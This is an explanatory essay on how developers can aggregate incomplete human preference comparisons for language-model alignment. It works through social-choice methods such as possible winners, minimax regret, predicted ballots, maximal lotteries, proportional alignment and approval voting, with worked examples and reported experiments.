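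The experiments needed several people to judge each pair, though in theory one is enough. Fewer judgments per pair add noise, but this raises the expected error of every set of reward models by the same amount, so it doesn't change which set is best.

### Keeping one person's answers together

Many developers could collect the missing information with little extra effort by storing a random code for each annotator with their answers, as PRISM and Community Alignment do. Even data from casual users may be enough. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024. They consider this average of 2.7 votes per user too low for repeated comparisons, but it exceeds the two that the linear model requires. However, those users wrote their own questions, so their preferences were probably related to what they asked.

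Linking an annotator's answers reduces their privacy. Twenty choices between two responses can form about a million patterns, so a person's answers can identify them almost as reliably as a name. Anyone who recognized a few of an annotator's choices could look up the rest, including answers about religion or politics. The prompts that annotators write may identify them even sooner.

Developers can limit this risk by linking each annotator's answers only two at a time. If an annotator makes 20 comparisons, the published dataset could use ten unrelated codes, each covering two answers. This would keep the data the two-comparison method needs without exposing the annotator's full profile. It would be less useful for EM-DPO, whose estimate of an annotator's type becomes more certain with each answer. Asking for the best of three or more responses requires no codes, because each answer already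 contains linked comparisons, but a developer may need many more people to detect the same division.

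## How to choose a response when ballots are incomplete

Developers who can't collect the missing answers still have to choose a response. The five main strategies differ in what data they need and how they treat the missing answers.

| Strategy | Data it needs | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Consider every way of completing the ballots | Each person's answers, kept together, on a fixed list of responses | Rankings of sushi and an Irish election |
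| Predict each person's full ranking | Enough answers per person to fit a personal model | Dilemmas for self-driving cars, and food donations |
| Count partial ballots as they are | A record of how many answers each person gave | Language models, in the case of weighting by ballot size |
| Use only the vote shares for each pair | Anonymous comparisons that cover every pair | Language models with 2 and 3 billion parameters |
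| Ask for approval instead of rankings | Several yes-or-no votes per person, and control over who sees which response | Online discussions, and a set of principles for one language model |

### Possible and necessary winners

A ballot can be incomplete because the voter refuses to compare some candidates, or because the voter has a full ranking that nobody has fully recorded. Konczak and Lang drew this distinction in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (2005). For voters who have a full ranking, they proposed considering every completion, meaning every set of full rankings that agrees with the reported answers. A candidate is a necessary winner if it wins in all completions and a possible winner if it wins in at least one.

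Suppose a developer uses Borda count to choose among a, b and c. One annotator reports a ≻ b ≻ c, another reports only b ≻ c, and a third reports only c ≻ a. Each of the two incomplete ballots can be completed in three ways, so there are nine ways to complete both. The table gives the points for a, b and c in each.

| Second annotator | Third: b ≻ c ≻ a | Third: c ≻ b ≻ a | Third: c ≻ a ≻ b |
|---|---|---|---|
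| a ≻ b ≻ c | 4–4–1 | 4–3–2 | 5–2–2 |
| b ≻ a ≻ c | 3–5–1 | 3–4–2 | 4–3–2 |
| b ≻ c ≻ a | 2–5–2 | 2–4–3 | 3–3–3 |

Response a wins outright in three completions and b in four. In one completion a and b tie for first, and in another all three responses tie. Every response is therefore a possible winner, though c can only tie for first, and none is a necessary winner.

A developer who finds a necessary winner can stop collecting data, but there is seldom one when each person makes only a few comparisons. Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare one pair from a list of ten responses, and 200 of them see a particular response. If it loses all 200 comparisons, it is still a possible Borda winner, because the other 800 annotators might rank it first and these 200 might rank it second. Lang notes in the 2020 survey *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* that almost every candidate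 is typically a possible winner when voters rank only the options they know.

The survey suggests counting the completions in which each candidate wins. In the example, b wins in the most. But counting treats all completions as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that people's unreported preferences are random.

Konczak and Lang also gave a quick test for necessary winners, which compares a candidate's lowest possible score with each rival's highest. The test is wrong because the two scores may not be possible in the same completion. Suppose two voters rank a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d, and a third reports only a ≻ b. Under Borda, a has at least 6 points and b has at most 7, so the test rejects a, even though a wins in every completion. Candidate b gets 7 only if the third voter ranks it second, and a then gets 8.

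Xia and Conitzer (2014), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, corrected an earlier mistake. They showed that a computer can find necessary Borda winners quickly. Finding possible Borda winners is NP-complete even if each ballot leaves at most four pairs undecided, so no fast general method is known. This difficulty applies to long lists, but for a fixed short list, such as four responses, finding either kind of winner is manageable under any rule that is itself easy to compute.

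### The safest choice

A developer who has to decide now can ask how badly each choice might turn out. Lu and Boutilier, in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, define a response's maximum regret as the most points by which it could trail the winner:

$$\mathrm{MR}(a)=\max_{v}\Big[\max_{a'}s(a',v)-s(a,v)\Big],$$

where $v$ ranges over the completions and $s(a,v)$ is a's score in completion $v$. Their rule, minimax regret, picks the response with the smallest maximum regret. If that number is zero, the response is certain to win or tie.

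In the three-annotator example, a could trail by 3 points (2–5–2), b by 3 (5–2–2) and c by 4 (3–5–1), so a and b are equally safe. The developer can also use this method to choose the next question, by looking for one that could close the gap between the current choice and the rival that could beat it by the most. Here, the developer should ask the second or third annotator to compare a with b. If the annotator prefers a, a is certain to win or tie. If the annotator prefers b, b can trail by at most one point.

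Lu and Boutilier tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, revealing one comparison at a time. Their method identified the Borda winner after about 11.8 comparisons per person. Choosing questions at random took 20.6, and an efficient sorting method would have needed 25 to get each person's full ranking. The method took 18.6 comparisons per voter on 3,662 ballots from a Dublin constituency with 12 candidates, but the maximum regret fell to 18% of its starting value after only 5.8. These reductions are large, but RLHF annotators often answer just one question about a prompt.

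The safest response may be one that can't win. Suppose five voters each give a point to two responses. One voter chooses a and b, and another chooses b and c. The other three haven't finished voting, but each will choose a, c or both, and none will choose b. So b ends with 2 points, while a and c have at least 5 between them, so at least one of them must beat b. But b is still the safest choice because it can trail the winner by at most 2 points, while a or c could trail by 3. Lu and Boutilier see no problem with choosing b, and a developer who mainly wants to avoid bad outcomes might agree.

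A more serious weakness is that the organizer can steer the result by choosing which questions to ask. *Manipulative Elicitation* (Dey, 2017) gives an example with plurality. Suppose nine of ten voters rank x first and one ranks w first. The organizer asks each voter only to compare w with the responses they rank below it. Given these answers, w could lose by at most nine votes to one, while any other response could lose to w by ten votes to none. Minimax regret therefore picks w.

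Dey proved that under the common scoring-based rules, an organizer who knows the voters' rankings can do this for any response that doesn't have the worst possible score. Requiring a minimum number of voters to compare each pair makes the manipulation hard to compute in general, but doesn't rule it out.

### Predicted ballots

Minimax regret guards against every completion, however unlikely. A person's other answers often make some completions much more likely than others, and virtual democracy uses those answers to predict how the person would vote. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system for dilemmas involving self-driving cars, using data from 1.3 million people who had visited the Moral Machine website. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) outlines the method,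 which has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons from each voter.
2. Fit a model of each voter's preferences.
3. Summarize the individual models in a single model that approximates everyone's preferences.
4. When a dilemma arises, apply a voting rule to the predicted preferences over the available options.

This approach can handle options that nobody has judged, which a reward model must also do. Possible winners and minimax regret are little help for such options, because a response with no votes could rank anywhere.

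The 2019 project WeBuildAI applied the idea to a service that delivers donated food. Employees, donors, recipient organizations and volunteers built models of their views, and the models voted on where donations should go. According to *WeBuildAI*, participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the process improved procedural fairness. Their confidence doesn't show that the models would predict their choices in unfamiliar cases.

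The models may assign annotators votes they wouldn't cast. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a to b, the rest prefer b, and each has answered one other yes-or-no question. Of those who prefer b, 55% answered yes, compared with 45% of those who prefer a. A yes raises the chance that an annotator prefers b from 40% to only 45%, so the best guess for every annotator is that they prefer a. If the developer records each model's most likely vote, the 60% majority becomes unanimous. A rule that protects unanimous preferences, such as leximax Copeland, would then protect the preference for a over b, even though 40% of annotators prefer b.

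Adding up the predicted probabilities instead of the most likely votes would restore the 60%. Fitting models to larger groups can also make them more reliable. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) fits one Plackett–Luce model per country to the Moral Machine data, noting that earlier work had found grouping people by country more accurate. It then combines the models' votes under rules designed to share influence fairly over a series of decisions. But using one model per country gives everyone in a country the same ballot, which hides any disagreement among them.

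### Partial ballots counted as they are

*Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation* (2010) distinguishes a missing answer from a judgment that two responses are incomparable. An annotator who finds two responses incomparable has no hidden preference to predict, so it makes more sense to change the voting rule than to complete the ballot.

One simple version of Borda gives a response a full point for each reported win and half a point for each pair the ballot leaves open. In the three-annotator example, a and b tie with 3.5 points and c has 2. Averaging the ordinary Borda scores over the nine completions gives b 3.67 points, a 3.33 and c 2. The results differ because b ranks above a in two of the three completions of the ballot with only b ≻ c, and in two of the three completions of the ballot with only c ≻ a. If these two annotators find a and b incomparable, averaging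 gives b credit for preferences they don't have.

#### The weight of a long ballot

Developers also have to decide whether people who answer more questions should have more influence. Pooling gives every comparison the same weight. At one stage, about 20 people had made 80% of Anthropic's comparisons, so they had 80% of the influence. InstructGPT's training instead gave every ranking the same weight, whatever its length.

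In 2019, Zoi Terzopoulou and Ulle Endriss studied rules that weight voters by the number of pairs they compare. They found that a limited form of majority rule requires every comparison to have the same weight, however many pairs a voter compares. Suppose two annotators compare all six pairs among four responses and both prefer a to b, while a third compares only a with b and prefers b. If each comparison's weight is one divided by the number of pairs its annotator compared, a gets 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 and b gets 1, so b beats a even though two of the three annotators prefer a.

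The opposite conclusion follows if voters must not be able to gain by agreeing to copy each other's answers. Terzopoulou and Endriss proved that this requires weights inversely proportional to ballot length. Suppose one annotator reports only a ≻ b, another reports only c ≻ d, and each then adds the other's answer to their ballot. If every comparison has equal weight, a's support against b doubles from 1 to 2. If weights are divided by ballot length, each copy of a ≻ b counts for 1/2, so the support stays at 1.

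For RLHF, this protection against long ballots seems more useful when annotators choose how much to answer, since those with the most time may not be typical. When the developer assigns the questions, a short ballot doesn't indicate the annotator's effort or interest, so equal weight per comparison is easier to defend.

#### Arrow's theorem without complete rankings

Arrow's theorem concerns methods that turn any set of complete rankings into a collective ranking of three or more candidates. It states that no such method can satisfy three conditions:

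- The method is Pareto optimal, so it respects unanimous preferences.
- The collective order of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always determine the outcome.

A developer could satisfy all three conditions with a partial order that ranks one response above another only when every annotator prefers it, and leaves all other pairs unranked. But this method can leave too many pairs unranked to choose a response. In the electorate where 60% rank a ≻ b ≻ c, 35% rank b ≻ c ≻ a and 5% rank c ≻ b ≻ a, no preference is unanimous, so all three responses remain unranked.

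Maria Silvia Pini, Francesca Rossi and colleagues showed that a weaker form of Arrow's problem remains if the collective order must have a single best response. Any method that satisfies the conditions on unanimity and pairs then gives some voter a veto, so the outcome never ranks b above a when that voter prefers a. Borda count avoids this by giving up the condition on pairs, since its order of a and b can depend on how voters rank c. Leaving pairs unranked doesn't help a developer for long, because a reward model has to score every response.

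### Choosing at random from pairwise shares

Anonymous comparisons can't be used to predict or weight individual ballots, but they still show what share of people prefer each response in a pair. Those shares are enough to apply rules such as Borda and Copeland, as well as two methods that assign each response a probability. Assigning probabilities suits a language model because it already samples its responses from a probability distribution.

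#### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to responses so that one drawn at random wins at least half the time against any other response or lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the target of Nash learning from human feedback is a maximal lottery.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c and 60% prefer c to a. The majorities form a cycle, with margins of 20, 40 and 20 percentage points. Let the lottery draw the responses with probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$. To break even against a and against b, it needs

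$$20\,p_c-20\,p_b=0,\qquad 20\,p_a-40\,p_c=0.$$

The solution is a lottery that chooses a with probability 50% and b and c with probability 25% each. It also breaks even against c. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The Borda scores of a, b and c are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, so standard RLHF would favor b, which the lottery chooses only 25% of the time.

When a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always picks it. Adding near-copies of a response doesn't lower the probability of the other responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that forced choices are harmless if indifferent people choose at random. Nash learning also has the lowest possible distortion among methods that use one comparison per person.

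The researchers tested it on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with simulated votes on a favorite color. In one population, three fifths of voters ranked blue ≻ red ≻ green and two fifths ranked red ≻ green ≻ blue. RLHF almost always gave red, the Borda winner, while a Nash learning method almost always gave blue, the majority's favorite. With green removed, both gave blue. When the preferences formed an even cycle, RLHF converged on green, and Nash learning gave each color about a third of the time. These results match the theory, but a prompt with three one-word answers is much simpler than ordinary conversation, where the model can't try every response.

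Maximal lotteries can also, oddly, lower a response's probability when it gains supporters. If a's majority over b in the cycle grows from 60% to 70%, the probabilities become 40% for a, 20% for b and 40% for c. The larger majority weakens b, which beats c. This helps c, which beats a, so a's probability falls.

#### Population-proportional alignment

In the 60/35/5 electorate, a maximal lottery gives a every time, although 40% of people rank it last. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* instead aims for each response's share of first choices, using the upper limits that comparisons put on those shares. The method, called population-proportional alignment, takes each response's limit $u_i$, which is its lowest share of the vote against any other response, and sets

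$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

For the 60/35/5 electorate, the limits of 60%, 40% and 5% add up to 105%, so the model outputs response a 57% of the time, b 38% and c 5%. In general, a response's probability is at least its true first-place share divided by the sum of the limits, which here is at least 95% of that share. Developers can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons, and it holds for every population that could have produced them.

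The guarantee is weaker when the votes are close. If every pair among three responses splits evenly, each response gets one third, even if half the population ranks one of them first. That response then gets only two thirds of its share. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that, with M responses, no method limited to pairwise data can guarantee more than 2/M of each share, which is 20% for ten responses.

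The method is also sensitive to near-copies. If the developer adds a copy of response *a* to the 60/35/5 electorate and people split evenly between the two, each has a limit of 50%. Together they get 69% of the probability, up from 57% for *a* alone, even though nobody's opinion of that kind of response has changed.

If a share w of people have the same favorite, they can't raise its probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. For example, a group of 40% can't give its favorite more than a 70% chance of being chosen. An additional setting shifts probability toward responses with high limits, and the method becomes minimax when this setting is at its extreme.

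In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional method gave every film at least 49% of its share on average, while RLHF and Nash learning both gave some films nothing. But films drawn by the proportional method beat a randomly chosen film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. The table compares the proportional method with DPO. Each kind of response received some fraction of its first-place share, and the "lowest fraction" is the smallest of these. The win rate is against the original model.

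| Test | Lowest fraction, proportional | Lowest fraction, DPO | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite color | 8.8% | 0.0% | 61.6% | 85.7% |
| Level of expertise | 14.3% | 13.2% | 76.1% | 77.0% |
| Style | 50.1% | 37.9% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The method improved proportionality in all three tests, though barely in one. In the color test, which had ten options, the trained model fell well short of the 20% minimum that the formula guarantees. None of the tests measured human preferences, because the color votes were simulated and GPT-4.1 supplied the other comparisons.

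### Approval votes

Developers can also change the question. On Polis, participants vote to agree or disagree with one another's comments. The Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing had 197 comments, and each participant voted on about 11 of them. The aim is to choose a few comments that represent the participants. Listing the most popular ones can fail badly, because if 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, only the first set appears on the list.

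Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, looked for a fairer list of comments. Their basic condition, justified representation, is that if at least 1/k of participants all approve the same comment, at least one of them must approve something on a list of k comments. A stronger version requires more for larger groups that agree on more comments. For example, if at least 3/k of participants all approve the same three comments, at least one of them must approve at least three comments on the list.

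Missing votes make even the basic condition hard to meet. Suppose the list has room for two comments. Half the participants approve only comment 1, and the other half approve only comments 2 and 3. The list must include comment 1, or half the participants will have no comment they approve. But if no participant votes on more than one comment, the three look identical, because each has 50% approval. Choosing two of them at random would then leave out comment 1 a third of the time.

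When there are many comments, few people will happen to vote on both comments in a particular pair. If the platform decides in advance what to show each person, the number of questions it needs grows at least as fast as the square of the number of comments. For some longer lists, it grows at least as fast as the eleventh power, so doubling the number of comments multiplies the questions by about 2,000.

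Halpern and colleagues solve this by choosing which comments to ask about as votes come in. Their algorithm starts with any list of comments and shows it to new participants along with some other comments. Each participant gives the list 1 point for the first comment they approve on it, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The algorithm swaps in a new comment when the swap raises the list's average score enough. This favors comments that appeal to people who approve of nothing on the list. The number of participants needed now grows only slightly faster than the number of comments, but each participant has to vote on more comments than the list contains.

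The researchers tested the approach on 13 Polis discussions, with 20 votes per participant. They filled in missing votes statistically to simulate participants' answers, and removed comments with more than 60% approval because those made the task too easy. A refined version of the algorithm, which also reuses earlier votes, passed a strict test of representation in 83% of cases, compared with 62% for listing the most approved comments, even with access to every vote. In data that combined a general political forum on Reddit with a conservative one, about a quarter of voters liked at most one of the ten most approved comments.

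A developer who already has a list can check it without collecting the missing votes. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) shows that a computer can quickly determine whether a list would satisfy justified representation no matter how those votes turn out.

Approval votes don't show which of two approved responses a person prefers, and comments that arrive late may get too few votes for the guarantees to cover them. Approval voting also produces a list, while a language model usually gives one answer at a time. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project avoided part of this problem in 2023 by asking about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for an AI model using Polis, and Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting list. But the participants voted only on general principles, so they didn't decide how the model should apply them in a particular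 conversation.
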